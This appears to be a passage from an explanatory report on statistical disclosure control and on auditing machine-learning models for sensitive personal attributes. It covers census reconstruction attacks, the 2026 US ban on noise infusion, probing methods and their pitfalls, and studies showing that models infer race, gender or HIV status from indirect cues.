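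Suppose the office instead blanked out the number of females in group A because it is only 1. The other figures show two females in total and one in group B, so the missing number must be 1. To prevent this subtraction, the office also has to withhold figures that are harmless in themselves, a practice statisticians call complementary suppression.

The Bureau relied on suppression before 1990. In 1970, for instance, it withheld tables that covered fewer than five households. Abowd and Hawes report that the Bureau switched to swapping because users complained about the gaps, and because it realised its rules did not fully prevent people from being identified.

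With noise infusion, every count for the block might be off by one or two. The outsider then can't treat the counts as exact equations, and the solution that fits them best may describe people who do not exist. The noise also makes the counts for a single block unreliable, but the errors partly cancel out when users add blocks together, so figures for larger areas are more reliable.

Abowd and colleagues repeated their attack on the 2010 data with different protections. The table covers the same 3.4 million people and the accurate list of names.

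| Protection | People matched | Race and ethnicity right |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping as done in 2010 | 2.42 million | 95.2% |
| Swapping 5% of homes | 3.19 million | 97.4% |
| Swapping 50% of homes | 2.01 million | 77.9% |
| Noise system of the 2020 census | 0.67 million | 21.8% |

Swapping 5% of homes protected people less than the 2010 method, which focused on unusual households. Even after swapping half of all homes, the attacker was still right about three-quarters of the time, and most statistics were far less accurate than under the 2020 system. Under the 2020 system, which is based on differential privacy, the attacker did about as well as someone guessing in proportion to the block's make-up.

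The noise system makes records less accurate, most clearly on small blocks. On blocks with fewer than ten people, only 8% of the records it produced matched the true answers on block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity, compared with 77% on blocks of 1,000 people or more.

Suppression would have been worse for many users. Abowd and colleagues estimated that the rules of the 1980 census would have withheld up to 87.7% of the block-level tables that states need to draw electoral districts of equal population. Even then, the rules would not have guaranteed protection, because they did not include complementary suppression.

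### The US ban on noise

On June 4, 2026, the US Department of Commerce barred the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using the method that had done best in this comparison. Its *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (DAO 216-26, 2026) makes accuracy and objectivity a primary objective and states that "any use of noise infusion is inconsistent with the Department's policies". Coarsening is the preferred method for every product, and the agencies may use suppression only as a last resort, if the law prohibits coarsening or if coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability.

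The order also says that it must be read as consistent with existing law. The Census Act still forbids any publication that could let someone identify the data a particular person provided. If coarsening a table cannot prevent such identification, the agency has to withhold figures.

In August, the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* explained that the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones). It therefore rules out the main protections used in both the 2010 and 2020 censuses. The Bureau said noise had raised concerns about the accuracy and trustworthiness of its statistics, and called the order a positive shift. It acknowledged that the permitted methods can reduce the amount and detail of published data, especially for small areas and groups. Products already published, such as the 2020 census, are unchanged.

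Dwork (2026) argued in *An American privacy emergency*, a post co-signed by other leading computer scientists, that coarsening can make figures useless without making them safe. Part of the argument comes from the economist Nathan Goldschlag. If a county has one brewery, publishing the number of brewery workers reveals how many people that firm employs. If it has two, each owner can subtract their own staff from the total to learn the other's. If the office withholds the figure to prevent this, someone who wants to open a brewery cannot judge the local market.

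Dwork and her co-signatories also give the example of a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To avoid publishing a figure for any single firm, the statistical office merges categories, publishing total beer-related employment for each town and total employment in brewing and in bottling for the whole county. Suppose the North Bend brewery employs 12 people and its bottler 8, while the South Bend brewery employs 30 and its bottler 5. The town totals are 20 and 35, and the industry totals are 42 and 13.

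These four totals do not reveal any firm's size, since the North Bend brewery could have anything from 7 to 20 workers. A fifth total can. In the example, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned. If the office also published their combined employment, 17, an outsider could solve for all four firms:

1. North Bend's total minus the bottling total is 20 − 13 = 7. The North Bend bottler is in both, so it cancels out, and the North Bend brewery must have 7 more workers than the South Bend bottler.
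2. Together these two firms have 17 workers, so the brewery has 12 and the bottler 5.
3. Subtraction from the other totals gives the remaining two firms.

Every published figure combines two firms, so each one looks safe on its own. An office that relies on coarsening has to check all its tables together, including those from earlier years. The 2010 census is a full-scale example, because its block tables already used age bands.

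The example doesn't prove that differential privacy is the right tool for business data. In *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW*, Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2026) point out that a few very large firms often account for much of a total. Noise large enough to hide such a firm can ruin the figure, so standard differential privacy suits these data badly. The older methods struggle with them too.

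Dwork and the co-signatories also say that the order served political interests and bypassed legally required procedures. They cite a complaint by the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by White House budget director Russell Vought, that differential privacy would make it impossible to find out whether individuals are citizens, even if the census included a citizenship question. Desfontaines (2026) makes the more general point in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that banning some methods does not remove the trade-off between privacy and detail.

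Soon after the order, Wang's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (NPR, 2026) reported that the order could reduce the data available for drawing electoral districts. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) reports that by August the order had indefinitely delayed the one-year figures from the American Community Survey, a large annual survey that local governments and businesses rely on. It adds that officials were using the order to justify removing some demographic information from the census, and that even critics of the noise added to 2020 census data were deeply concerned about the ban.

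The Bureau described a slower change. It said that the order would not affect the release dates of many products, that the American Community Survey would switch fully to the permitted methods by 2029, and that it would publish trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027. In September, the researcher danah boyd wrote in *Today's Census News is a Big Deal* (2026) that the ban had already delayed critical data. Nobody outside the Bureau can yet run the attack on the 2030 tables, because the Bureau has not decided how coarse they will be.

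### Models trained on aggregates

By the data-processing inequality, a model trained on aggregates cannot contain more information about Ruth than those aggregates and its other training data do. But if the aggregates determine her record, as they did for 97 million people in 2010, the model could contain the whole record. The clinic therefore cannot conclude that its model is free of individual data merely because it never supplied any rows.

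How much a model reveals about individual records would depend on how closely it reproduces the aggregate figures. Suppose the clinic trains on the share of missed appointments for each combination of age, department and hour, and Ruth is the only patient in one combination. A model that reproduces the table exactly will predict 0% or 100% for that combination, which reveals whether she came. A model that also draws on similar combinations might predict 15% whether or not she came. Anyone who also has the tables could try to rebuild the records directly from them, without using the model.

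If the clinic adds enough noise to its tables to satisfy differential privacy, the same guarantee covers any model trained only on those tables, because further calculation cannot weaken it. Coarsening the tables offers no such guarantee, because the next table the clinic publishes may supply the equation needed to solve for individual records.

These success rates do not apply to attacks on a model trained on the published figures. Abowd and colleagues, Muralidhar, and Mao and colleagues all gave the attacker the figures themselves, and none attacked a model. Their experiments therefore do not show how many of the original counts an outsider could recover by querying a model, or whether those counts would be precise enough to leave only one possible set of records.

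## How to measure what a model encodes about a person

An outsider who queries a model sees only its outputs, but the clinic can examine its own model's representations directly. Researchers do this with probes. A probe can score high for several reasons, only some of which mean that the model inferred anything about the person.

### Probing the clinic's model

Suppose the clinic deleted the HIV column from its training data, trained a neural network to predict missed appointments, and now wants to know whether the network encodes HIV status. The auditors need patients whose status they know, so someone has to keep a record of HIV status outside the training data. The clinic's 20 patients with HIV are too few, so it obtains records from other clinics until it has 1,000 patients with HIV and 1,000 without.

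1. The auditors run each patient's bookings through the finished network and save the numbers that one layer produces, say 64 for each booking.
2. Next to each list of 64 numbers, they write the patient's HIV status from the medical records.
3. They put 1,600 patients in a training group and keep 400 for the final test. All of one patient's bookings go into the same group. Otherwise the probe could learn to recognise Ruth's age and pharmacy from one booking and simply repeat her status for the next.
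4. They fit a linear probe, which multiplies each of the 64 numbers z by a weight w and turns the sum into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(w·z + b)), where b is a constant. They also fit a non-linear probe, usually a small neural network, which can combine the numbers in more complicated ways.
5. They count how often each probe is right about the 400 patients it has never seen.

If the linear probe does well, the representation contains HIV status in a form that later layers could easily use. If only the non-linear probe does well, the information is there but harder to extract, for example when department and hour reveal HIV status only in combination.

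Suppose the better probe is right 88% of the time. Half of the test patients have HIV, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. As with membership attacks, testing on equal numbers of people with and without the trait makes the probe look more useful than it would be in practice. Among the clinic's own 1,000 patients, a probe that was 88% accurate for both groups would flag about 18 who have HIV and 118 who do not.

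The auditors should also choose which layer to probe before they look at the 400 test patients, because the best of many attempts can score well by chance. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, searched 1,089 places inside the language model Mistral-7B for one where the distances between demographic groups matched how differently those groups answer Pew opinion surveys. Most of these places were attention heads, the components that move information between words. Robbani then shuffled the group labels and picked the best head again. In one shuffled run in twenty, that head reached a correlation of at least 0.34 to 0.46, depending on which pair of attributes defined the groups. For groups defined by race and religion, the best head on the real labels reached 0.45. When Robbani chose the head on one part of the data and scored it on another, the correlation fell to between 0.21 and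 0.32.

### Probes that learn the answer themselves

The probe may have learned from the 1,600 labelled patients which pharmacies people with HIV use. If so, it could infer HIV status even if the network only passed along the pharmacy column. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, notes that more flexible probes can learn a task themselves, and that probes can be accurate even on networks with random weights. The auditors can check for the second problem by probing an untrained copy of the clinic's network.

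To check whether a probe is memorising its training labels, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019, in which the probe also learns to predict random labels. For example, auditors toss a coin for each combination of department and pharmacy, and give every patient with that combination the result as a label. The network cannot have learned anything about these labels, so a probe that predicts them for new patients must have memorised the combinations. If the non-linear probe scores 88% on HIV and 85% on the coin tosses, most of its HIV score could be memorisation. A linear probe that scores 80% on HIV and 55% on the coin tosses is better evidence that the network encodes HIV status, despite its lower accuracy.

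Another check, which Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed in 2020, measures how much data the probe needs. Suppose the auditors must send a colleague the HIV status of 1,000 patients, and both already have the representations. Without a probe, each status takes one bit. With a probe that is 90% confident in each prediction and right 90% of the time, each takes about 0.47 bits on average. But the colleague must be able to build the same probe from the statuses already sent. If the probe needs 100 patients to become that accurate, the message takes about 100 + 900 × 0.47 = 523 bits. If it needs 800, the message takes about 894 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the shorter message indicates that HIV status was easy to read from the representation, while the longer one suggests that the probe had to learn how to infer it.

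### Inputs that give the answer away

A probe can pass both checks even if the network only copied a revealing input, such as the pharmacy column. The auditors therefore need to know how well someone could predict the status without the network.

Garg proposes comparing each probe with two reference points. The floor is how well a classifier does with a simple part of the input that the researcher has named in advance. The ceiling is how well the full input allows anyone to do. The difference between them is the headroom, and the share that the probe recovers is

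recovered headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a classifier that reads only department and pharmacy is right 80% of the time, and the best classifier on all the columns is right 90% of the time. A probe that is right 88% of the time then recovers (88 − 80) / (90 − 80), or 80%, of the gap between them. If department and pharmacy alone gave 87%, the same probe would recover only a third of the gap. If they gave 88%, the probe would provide no evidence that the network had combined the clues better than a simple classifier could.

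Garg applied the formula to scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, using R², the share of the variation in a quantity that a prediction explains. The probe reached 0.81 on one data set, where the floor was 0.60, and 0.57 on another, where the floor was 0.13. The probes therefore recovered nearly the same share of the headroom on both, 57% and 52%.

Headroom can shrink for two reasons. The simple inputs may already determine the answer, which raises the floor, or the full input may reveal little more than they do, which lowers the ceiling. Garg demonstrated the second with small networks that combined the results of made-up studies into one estimate. When the studies became noisier, the score of a probe for the total weight of the evidence fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share of headroom that the probe recovered rose from 78% to 82%, so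 the lower score didn't show that the networks had got worse at representing the evidence. Similarly, if the clinic removed the pharmacy column and the probe's score dropped, the network might be just as good as before at inferring HIV from the data it receives. Ruth would still be better off, because the network would receive less information about her.

The result depends on what the floor includes. Garg recommends stating this before looking at any scores and, if there is no obvious choice, reporting several floors, from the simplest to the richest. The ceiling is also difficult to estimate, and an estimate that is too low makes the recovered share look too large. Where Garg could not estimate the ceiling, as for most language models, the formula uses 1, the highest possible score, which can only lower a positive result.

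Some well-known claims pass this test. Researchers had found that probes of the language model Llama-2 could predict where in the world a named place is. Garg's floor, which used only the spelling of the names, reached an R² of 0.61, but the probes explained 70% to 77% of the variance it left unexplained. For places within New York City, the spelling alone reached 0.33, because the names often contain boroughs and numbers. Probes of two versions of the model scored 0.22 and 0.36, so they are no evidence that the model has a map of the city.

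### Reading a chatbot's users

Garg also re-examined an influential study of what a chatbot encodes about its user. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) probed Llama-2-Chat for users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. To get labeled conversations, they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with a given attribute, producing between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations for each attribute. They trained linear probes on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the other 20%.

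Chen and colleagues used two kinds of probe. A reading probe takes the model's internal numbers after an added prompt that asks about the user, and the reading probes were right between 94% and 98% of the time. A control probe takes the numbers at the end of the user's own message, and the researchers used these probes to change how the chatbot behaves.

Garg's baseline was a classifier that counted words, word pairs and short runs of letters in the conversation. It contained no language model and was trained only on the same role-played conversations.

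| | Guessing the most common answer | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording, across authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The word counter did as well as the reading probes, within its margin of error, and slightly better than every control probe. Using only the user's side of the conversation made almost no difference, so the clues were in what the pretend users wrote. When Garg trained the word counter on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy fell (last column), so part of what it had learned was GPT-3.5's writing style.

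Recovered headroom is not informative when the floors are this high. For age, the floor is only two percentage points below a perfect score, and each point represents a handful of test conversations. Garg's recovered headroom for the reading probes ranges from −0.24 for education to 0.27 for gender, and Garg relies on the raw comparison instead.

The reanalysis undermines the claim that accurate probes show a chatbot has computed something about its user. Chen and colleagues had argued that the probes were picking up more than the raw text, because their accuracy rose in deeper layers. But accuracy could also rise if the network gradually gathered information about the words into the place the probe reads, and the final accuracy is no higher than the word counter's.

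Garg does not conclude that the chatbot has no representation of its user. The pretend users were written to display the attribute, so a model that inferred it and a model that only stored the words would get the same score. To tell them apart, researchers would need conversations in which the clues are too subtle for a word counter. For example, a user who mentions sitting O-levels at an English school is probably over 50, because England abolished them in the 1980s. A word counter could learn this only if enough labelled users mentioned O-levels, but a chatbot could infer it from its general training.

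The reanalysis also does not weaken the finding that matters most for privacy, that someone who has the conversation can recover the attribute. If anything, it strengthens that finding, because even a simple word counter could do so. It is less clear how far this holds for real users. When 19 people tried a chatbot that displayed the probes' readings, the readings were 78% accurate after six turns, and less accurate for women than for men.

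### What steering adds

Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment that a word counter cannot reproduce. The weights of a linear probe define a direction, and shifting the model's internal numbers in that direction raises the probability the probe assigns to, say, "high socioeconomic status". The researchers made this shift while the chatbot was answering and checked whether the answer changed to suit such a user. They tried 30 questions per attribute, and the steering worked on 80% to 100% of them.

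This is evidence that the chatbot's answers depend on those numbers, so the probes found more than an unused copy of the text. It is less clear what the numbers represent. If GPT-3.5 gave its female characters a warmer writing style, the direction for "female" would include warmth, and the chatbot might be responding to that. Experimenters can also change the numbers more than any real conversation would, which may alter the answers in ways that never occur in ordinary use.

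Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) took a step towards answering this in a follow-up study, *What Kind of User Are You?* They measured separately how the user's attributes in the conversation change the probe's reading, and how changing the model's internal representation changes its output. If both effects exist, an attribute can affect the answer through the representation. They concluded that it does in several open-weight chatbots. The study again used artificial conversations because data on real users are scarce.

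### Labels that do not describe real people

A probe learns whatever its labels mean in the training data. In these studies, the label "female" meant a language model's idea of how a woman writes. Measurement researchers ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the intended concept rather than something correlated with it.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this for race and gender in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. An earlier version, from January 2026, was titled *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*. In that title, "probing" means putting clues about the user into a prompt and looking at the model's answers, without examining its internal numbers. The results are still relevant to classifier probes, because the labels for those probes often come from the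 same kinds of clue.

One study used 14.8 million prompts in which a user asks for medical, legal or salary advice, choosing questions whose right answer does not depend on race or gender. It signalled that the user was Black or White in four ways: a first name, an explicit statement, earlier conversations by people of that group, or, for Black users, African American English. If these signals were interchangeable, each should have changed the answers to the same prompts in the same way. The changes produced by different lists of names had a correlation of 0.99. Names and explicit statements agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84, but the average correlation between dialect and the other signals was only 0.49.

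The way a user's race was signalled affected the answers more than the race itself. Answers to Black and White users had a correlation of 0.98 when their race was signalled in the same way, while answers to users of the same race had a correlation of 0.66 when it was signalled in different ways. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, one clue indicated a bias in favour of Black users and another indicated a bias against them. Relying on a single clue would have given a different direction of bias from the majority of clues in 32% of cases.

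One reason is that the models often failed to infer the user's race from the clue in the prompt. The researchers asked the models to guess the race of the user behind each prompt. The table shows how often two of the models answered "Black" when the clue was meant to signal a Black user.

| Clue | Llama-3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
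| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversations | under 2% | under 2% |

A third model, OLMo-2, never guessed that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than the other two models' answers did. It was apparently responding to the form of the language. A probe trained on dialect could score well on this model by finding a representation of grammar and be mistaken for a race probe.

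An auditor can guard against this by training the probe on one kind of clue and testing it on others. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) first locates the representations using 2,500 artificial dialogues in which users state their gender, race or class, then examines them when users mention only details such as a name or an occupation. The clinic could train its probe on patients from some clinics and test it on patients from others, where different pharmacies serve people with HIV.

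### What the model assumes and what is true

Even with real people and reliable labels, a probe can fail to measure what a model assumes about a person. Suppose a chatbot wrongly assumes that a male nurse is a woman. A probe trained on people's real gender is scored as correct if it predicts "male" for him, even though the chatbot assumed he was female.

*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from Transluce, a non-profit lab that studies how AI systems work, defines a model's "revealed belief" about a user as whatever its later answers take for granted. For example, if a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has revealed the belief that the user lives in Japan. To measure these beliefs, the researchers asked the model follow-up questions, generated several answers to each, and had another language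 model judge what each answer assumed.

Instead of training a probe for each attribute, the researchers trained a decoder, a copy of the language model that receives another copy's internal numbers and answers questions about them in plain English, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" They built its training data from artificial prompts covering 80 attributes, such as how often the user exercises, and kept only the examples in which the model's answers agreed with the attribute in the prompt. The decoder could also answer questions about attributes left out of its training.

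They then tested the decoder on PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose participants had reported their own gender. For Llama-3.1 8B, the decoder matched the participant's real gender in 61% of cases, while asking the model directly was right in 56%. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief in 73% of cases, more often than a linear probe trained on real gender did. So it was better at finding what the model assumed about people than what was true of them. That is useful for auditing the model's behaviour, but 61% accuracy would be of little use to an employer trying to learn the truth about someone.

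Revealed beliefs are hard to measure. When the researchers asked Llama to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whatever the conversation. They found only two requests that worked, one for an imaginary Wikipedia biography box and one for an imaginary obituary, and kept only conversations in which both gave the same gender. They found no suitable request for the larger 70B model, or for attributes other than gender. They compared the decoder with linear probes and direct questions but not with a word counter, so the result doesn't show how well one would have predicted the same beliefs. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, have since trained another decoder to predict a model's behaviour from its internal numbers.

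### Information that the model does not use

Whether the clinic's network uses HIV status needs an experiment that changes the representation and leaves everything else alone. One method is to erase the direction that the linear probe found. If z is the list of numbers for Ruth's booking and w the probe's weights, the auditors replace z with

z′ = z − ((w·z) / (w·w)) w

and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. The new list gives the same value for w·z, zero, for every patient, so that probe can no longer tell them apart. A freshly trained probe might still find HIV status in some other direction, so the auditors repeat the procedure until no linear probe works. If Ruth's predicted chance of missing her appointment then falls from 30% to 22%, the network was using something in the directions they erased.

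The network may be using information in these directions other than HIV status, such as the patient's department, which might affect attendance because one department has a long waiting list. To separate the two, the auditors could swap numbers between patients who have the same department, pharmacy and hour but differ in HIV status. If the prediction changes only when they swap numbers between patients from different departments, the network is using the department.

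The model in Robbani's study encoded real differences between groups but hardly used them in its output. Its task was to predict how members of a group, such as young Democrats, would answer survey questions. A probe trained on survey data to read a single attention head came 21% to 31% closer to the real answers than the model's own predictions did. Yet replacing the whole description of the group in the prompt with another group's changed those predictions by less than 2% of their error. Robbani also replaced each layer's activations in turn with those from another group. The clearest effect on the output was for one of the pairs of attributes that the model represented least faithfully, while the pair it represented best had no effect that remained significant after correction for the number of layers tested.

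Choi and colleagues found a similar gap between a decoder that read a single middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B and one that read all the layers. The two were about equally good at identifying what the model assumed. But when the researchers used each decoder to work out how to change the model's internal numbers so that it would assume, for example, that a woman was a man, only the all-layer decoder reliably changed the answers.

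They also tested their decoders by changing neurons that a separate method had identified as influencing which country the model assumes, including 14 for France and 8 for South Korea. Strengthening the French neurons made the model more likely to write "France" in a user's biography box, and the decoder's reading changed with it. This is better evidence than accuracy alone, because a decoder that had only learned to guess nationality from traces of the words would not be expected to respond to a change in the neurons.

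### What a null result shows

Suppose the auditors' probe scores 50% and the clinic announces that its model does not encode HIV status. The first thing to check is how many held-out patients the probe was tested on. With 400 patients, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. With 40, it is about 15 points, so the true accuracy could be as high as 65%.

Even a large test can miss a few exposed people. A probe that identified only one in fifty of the patients with HIV, and answered "no" for everyone else, would score 51%. Auditors should therefore also look at the patients the probe is most confident about, as Jayaraman and Evans did when they ranked hospital patients by how likely they were to be Hispanic.

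The probe may also have been applied to the wrong part of the model. Researchers often probe the residual stream, the running total to which every component of a language model adds its output, and information encoded in one component can be obscured in that sum. Robbani probed the residual stream for groups defined by race and religion and found a correlation with the survey data of 0.07, which is no better than chance. Averaging over four ways of phrasing the prompt raised it to 0.27. For religion and political party, the best reading of the residual stream gave 0.26, while individual attention heads gave between 0.50 and 0.52, even after correction for choosing the best head.

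A probe may also miss information because its labels don't match the way the model represents it. Othello-GPT is a small network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, in which players capture discs by flipping them to their own colour. Garg first computed a baseline that predicted each square's state from who had placed a disc there, ignoring flips, and it was right for 80% of squares. A linear probe that labelled each square black, white or empty scored only 74%, as if the network had not kept track of the flips. When Garg changed the labels to "mine", "theirs" and "empty", a linear probe scored 99%, against a baseline of 81%. The network did represent the board, but relative to the player about to move rather than by colour.

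Tests of a model's outputs can also miss what the model encodes about a person. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) compared what language models encode about users' expertise with how they answer, and concluded that tests of behaviour underestimate the demographic associations inside the models. A chatbot that treats two groups alike on a set of test questions may still encode which group a user belongs to and use that information in other situations.

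The auditors can make a null result more convincing by probing the same layer for something the network definitely received, such as the department. If that probe also fails, the layer is a poor place to look or the probe is broken. They can then estimate how much the network could encode about HIV status by training the best classifier they can on the permitted columns. If the classifier can't predict HIV status either, even with many thousands of patients, there is probably little for the network to encode. The data-processing inequality guarantees this only if the inputs are independent of HIV status, which no finite test can establish. If the classifier predicts HIV status correctly 90% of the time and the probe only 50%, the network has either discarded the information or stored it in a form the probe can't read, but the columns still reveal it.

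## Whether models form attributes they were never given

A neural network may learn to recognise a sensitive attribute as a side effect of learning something else. The clinic's network may therefore learn who has HIV even though the clinic deleted the HIV column to prevent this. Researchers have looked for this effect in models of medical records, photographs, medical scans and conversations.

### Overlearning

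Song and Shmatikov (2019) named the side effect in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. They trained networks on simple tasks, such as telling men from women in photographs of faces. They then used a second network as a probe to predict another attribute, such as race, from the first network's last hidden layer. The first network had never received race labels, and race and gender were almost unrelated in the photographs.

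The experiment closest to the clinic's case used the records of more than 55,000 patients, without their ages. One network learned to predict whether a patient scored above zero on an index of mortality risk. A second network then had to place each patient in one of nine age bands.

The table covers five of the seven experiments and compares how often the second network was right with how often always guessing the most common answer would be. The last two columns show the results of censoring, the researchers' term for trying to remove the attribute during training. One method trains the network against an opponent that tries to predict the attribute, and the other penalises the network for retaining information about its input.

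| Original task | Attribute to recover | Guessing | Ordinary network | Censored with an opponent | Censored by penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality risk, from records | Age band | 16% | 33% | 32% | 27% |
| Gender, from faces | Race | 43% | 62% | 53% | 53% |
| Gender, from faces | Which of 500 people | 1% | 34% | 30% | 11% |
| Indoors or outdoors, from photographs | Which of 365 kinds of scene | 1% | 31% | 13% | 2% |
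| Author's age, from tweets | Which of 151 authors | 7% | 38% | 34% | no data |

Another experiment uses a stronger baseline than guessing the most common answer. The researchers adapted the trained networks to predict the sensitive attribute, using a labelled set only 2% to 10% as large as the original training data, and compared them with networks trained from scratch on the same small set. Networks first trained to classify gender outperformed those trained from scratch by 7 to 15 percentage points at identifying people, and networks first trained to predict a tweeter's age outperformed them by 7 to 13 points at identifying authors. With the medical records, the difference was between −1.2 and 0.4 points. Learning to predict mortality risk had not made age easier to extract, so that network may only have preserved information already present in the records.

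Excluding racial groups from the training data did not prevent models from learning features that distinguish race either. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, and the second network, working from these classifiers, still sorted White, Black, Asian and Indian faces correctly 61% to 62% of the time, about as often as with a classifier trained on the full collection. They suspect that some tasks require general features, such as the shapes and textures of faces, that also help recognise race or identity.

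They concluded that censoring either lowers accuracy on the original task or leaves the sensitive attribute recoverable. The tweets support this most clearly. Censoring cut accuracy on the author's age from 76% to 58%, yet the second network still picked the right author 34% of the time. The photographs of scenes are a counterexample, because the penalty method reduced recognition of the kind of scene almost to chance while accuracy on the original task fell only from 91.4% to 89.8%. An attack to undo censoring raised recognition of the scene from 2.3% to 3.1%. The attack worked better on faces, where it raised identification after the penalty method from 11% to 16%. All the known methods also require someone to list the attributes in advance and to have examples of them in the training data.

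### Race in medical images

Radiologists widely assumed that nobody could tell a patient's race from an x-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race and tested them on several kinds of scan. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen person with a trait higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

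The networks scored 0.94 to 0.99 on three collections of more than 200,000 chest x-rays each. They still scored 0.91 to 0.98 on x-rays from a collection they had not trained on, so they were probably not relying on one hospital's practices. The researchers then tested whether known differences between patients could explain the result, by training classifiers on those differences alone.

| What the classifier received | AUC for race |
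|---|---|
| Chest x-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body size together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Mammogram | 0.78–0.81 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |

Damaging the images did not remove the signal. In most cases, the networks were nearly as accurate with one ninth of an x-ray as with the whole. They also did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were x-rays. With added noise, the AUC was still 0.74 to 0.80. When the researchers trained on data in which diseases were equally common in each group, the AUC was 0.75, which fits less well with the claim that disease patterns play no part.

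Gichoya and colleagues never found the feature that reveals race. Other studies suggest that it differs between types of scan. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) examined a network that could predict race very accurately from heart MRI scans. The network responded most to fat under the skin and to imaging artefacts, and it remained accurate after the researchers removed the heart from the images.

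*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports weaker results from ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex well, including at other hospitals, but predicted race less accurately and did worse at hospitals they had not trained on. They were probably inferring race from other attributes. For example, if a hospital's Black patients are younger on average than its White patients, a network can use its own estimate of a patient's age as a clue to race.

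All these networks were trained with race labels. Their results show that race can be recovered from the images, but a network trained only to find disease might ignore it. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) tested this with models that detect disease in chest x-rays, eye scans and skin images. The researchers froze all but the last layer of each model and retrained that layer to predict age, race or sex. The frozen layers contained significant information about all three.

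*Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* (2024) reports a similar test, in which researchers retrained three breast-density models to predict race. These reached an AUC of 0.79 to 0.83, compared with 0.95 for a model trained on race from the start. The density models had evidently lost some of the information in the mammograms, or stored it in a form that was harder to recover. As with the face classifiers, it made no real difference whether the density model had seen patients of different races during training.

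Human judgment is a poor test of what a model can learn from an image. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), three radiologists with over ten years' experience judged the age, sex and race of patients from 480 chest x-rays. A probe on a general-purpose x-ray model did better, but it had learned from labelled examples, while the radiologists had not practised the task. Models may also infer protected attributes from tables like the clinic's, since Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues reported in *Bias in vital signs?* (2025) that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

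Probes can also miss what other methods find. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), which presents a set of tools for detecting unwanted clues in medical images, applied probes to the representations of chest x-ray models. The probes detected sex in most of the models but never race, while clustering methods and fairness tests flagged both.

### Stereotypes about names and jobs

Chatbot users often mention their name or job, and both are proxies for gender, race and class. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Paul Bouchaud and Pedro Ramaciotti tested whether language models make that link. They trained linear probes for four open-weight models on their own artificial dialogues. In these, users state these attributes and also mention someone who differs, such as a rich neighbour of a poor user, so the probes had to learn which description belonged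 to the user.

The same probes were then applied to users who had given only a name. In Magistral, a French model, the probes predicted the most common gender for each first name with an AUC of 0.989, and the most common race for each surname in the US census with an AUC of 0.984.

When users mentioned a job, the probes' gender readings rose with the share of women in that occupation, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 in the three larger models. Class readings followed wages less closely, with correlations of 0.70 in GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, and about 0.4 in the other two. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti traced the likely origin of these links in OLMo, whose training text is public. The more often that text described women in an occupation, the more strongly OLMo associated the occupation with women (a correlation of 0.80).

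A word counter matched Chen and colleagues' probes, but one would probably fail this test. If it were trained only on statements such as "I'm a woman", it would have no information about the name Emily. The link between the name and the gender must come from the model's weights, so these models do form an attribute that the user never gave.

However, models form the attribute from statistics about names, and the test measures agreement with those statistics. Suppose that 70 of every 100 people with a certain surname are Black. A model that classifies all of them as Black agrees perfectly with the census but is wrong about 30 people, because the surname alone can't distinguish those 30 from the other 70. The model has therefore learned a stereotype about the name, which is often right, but has no knowledge of the individual.

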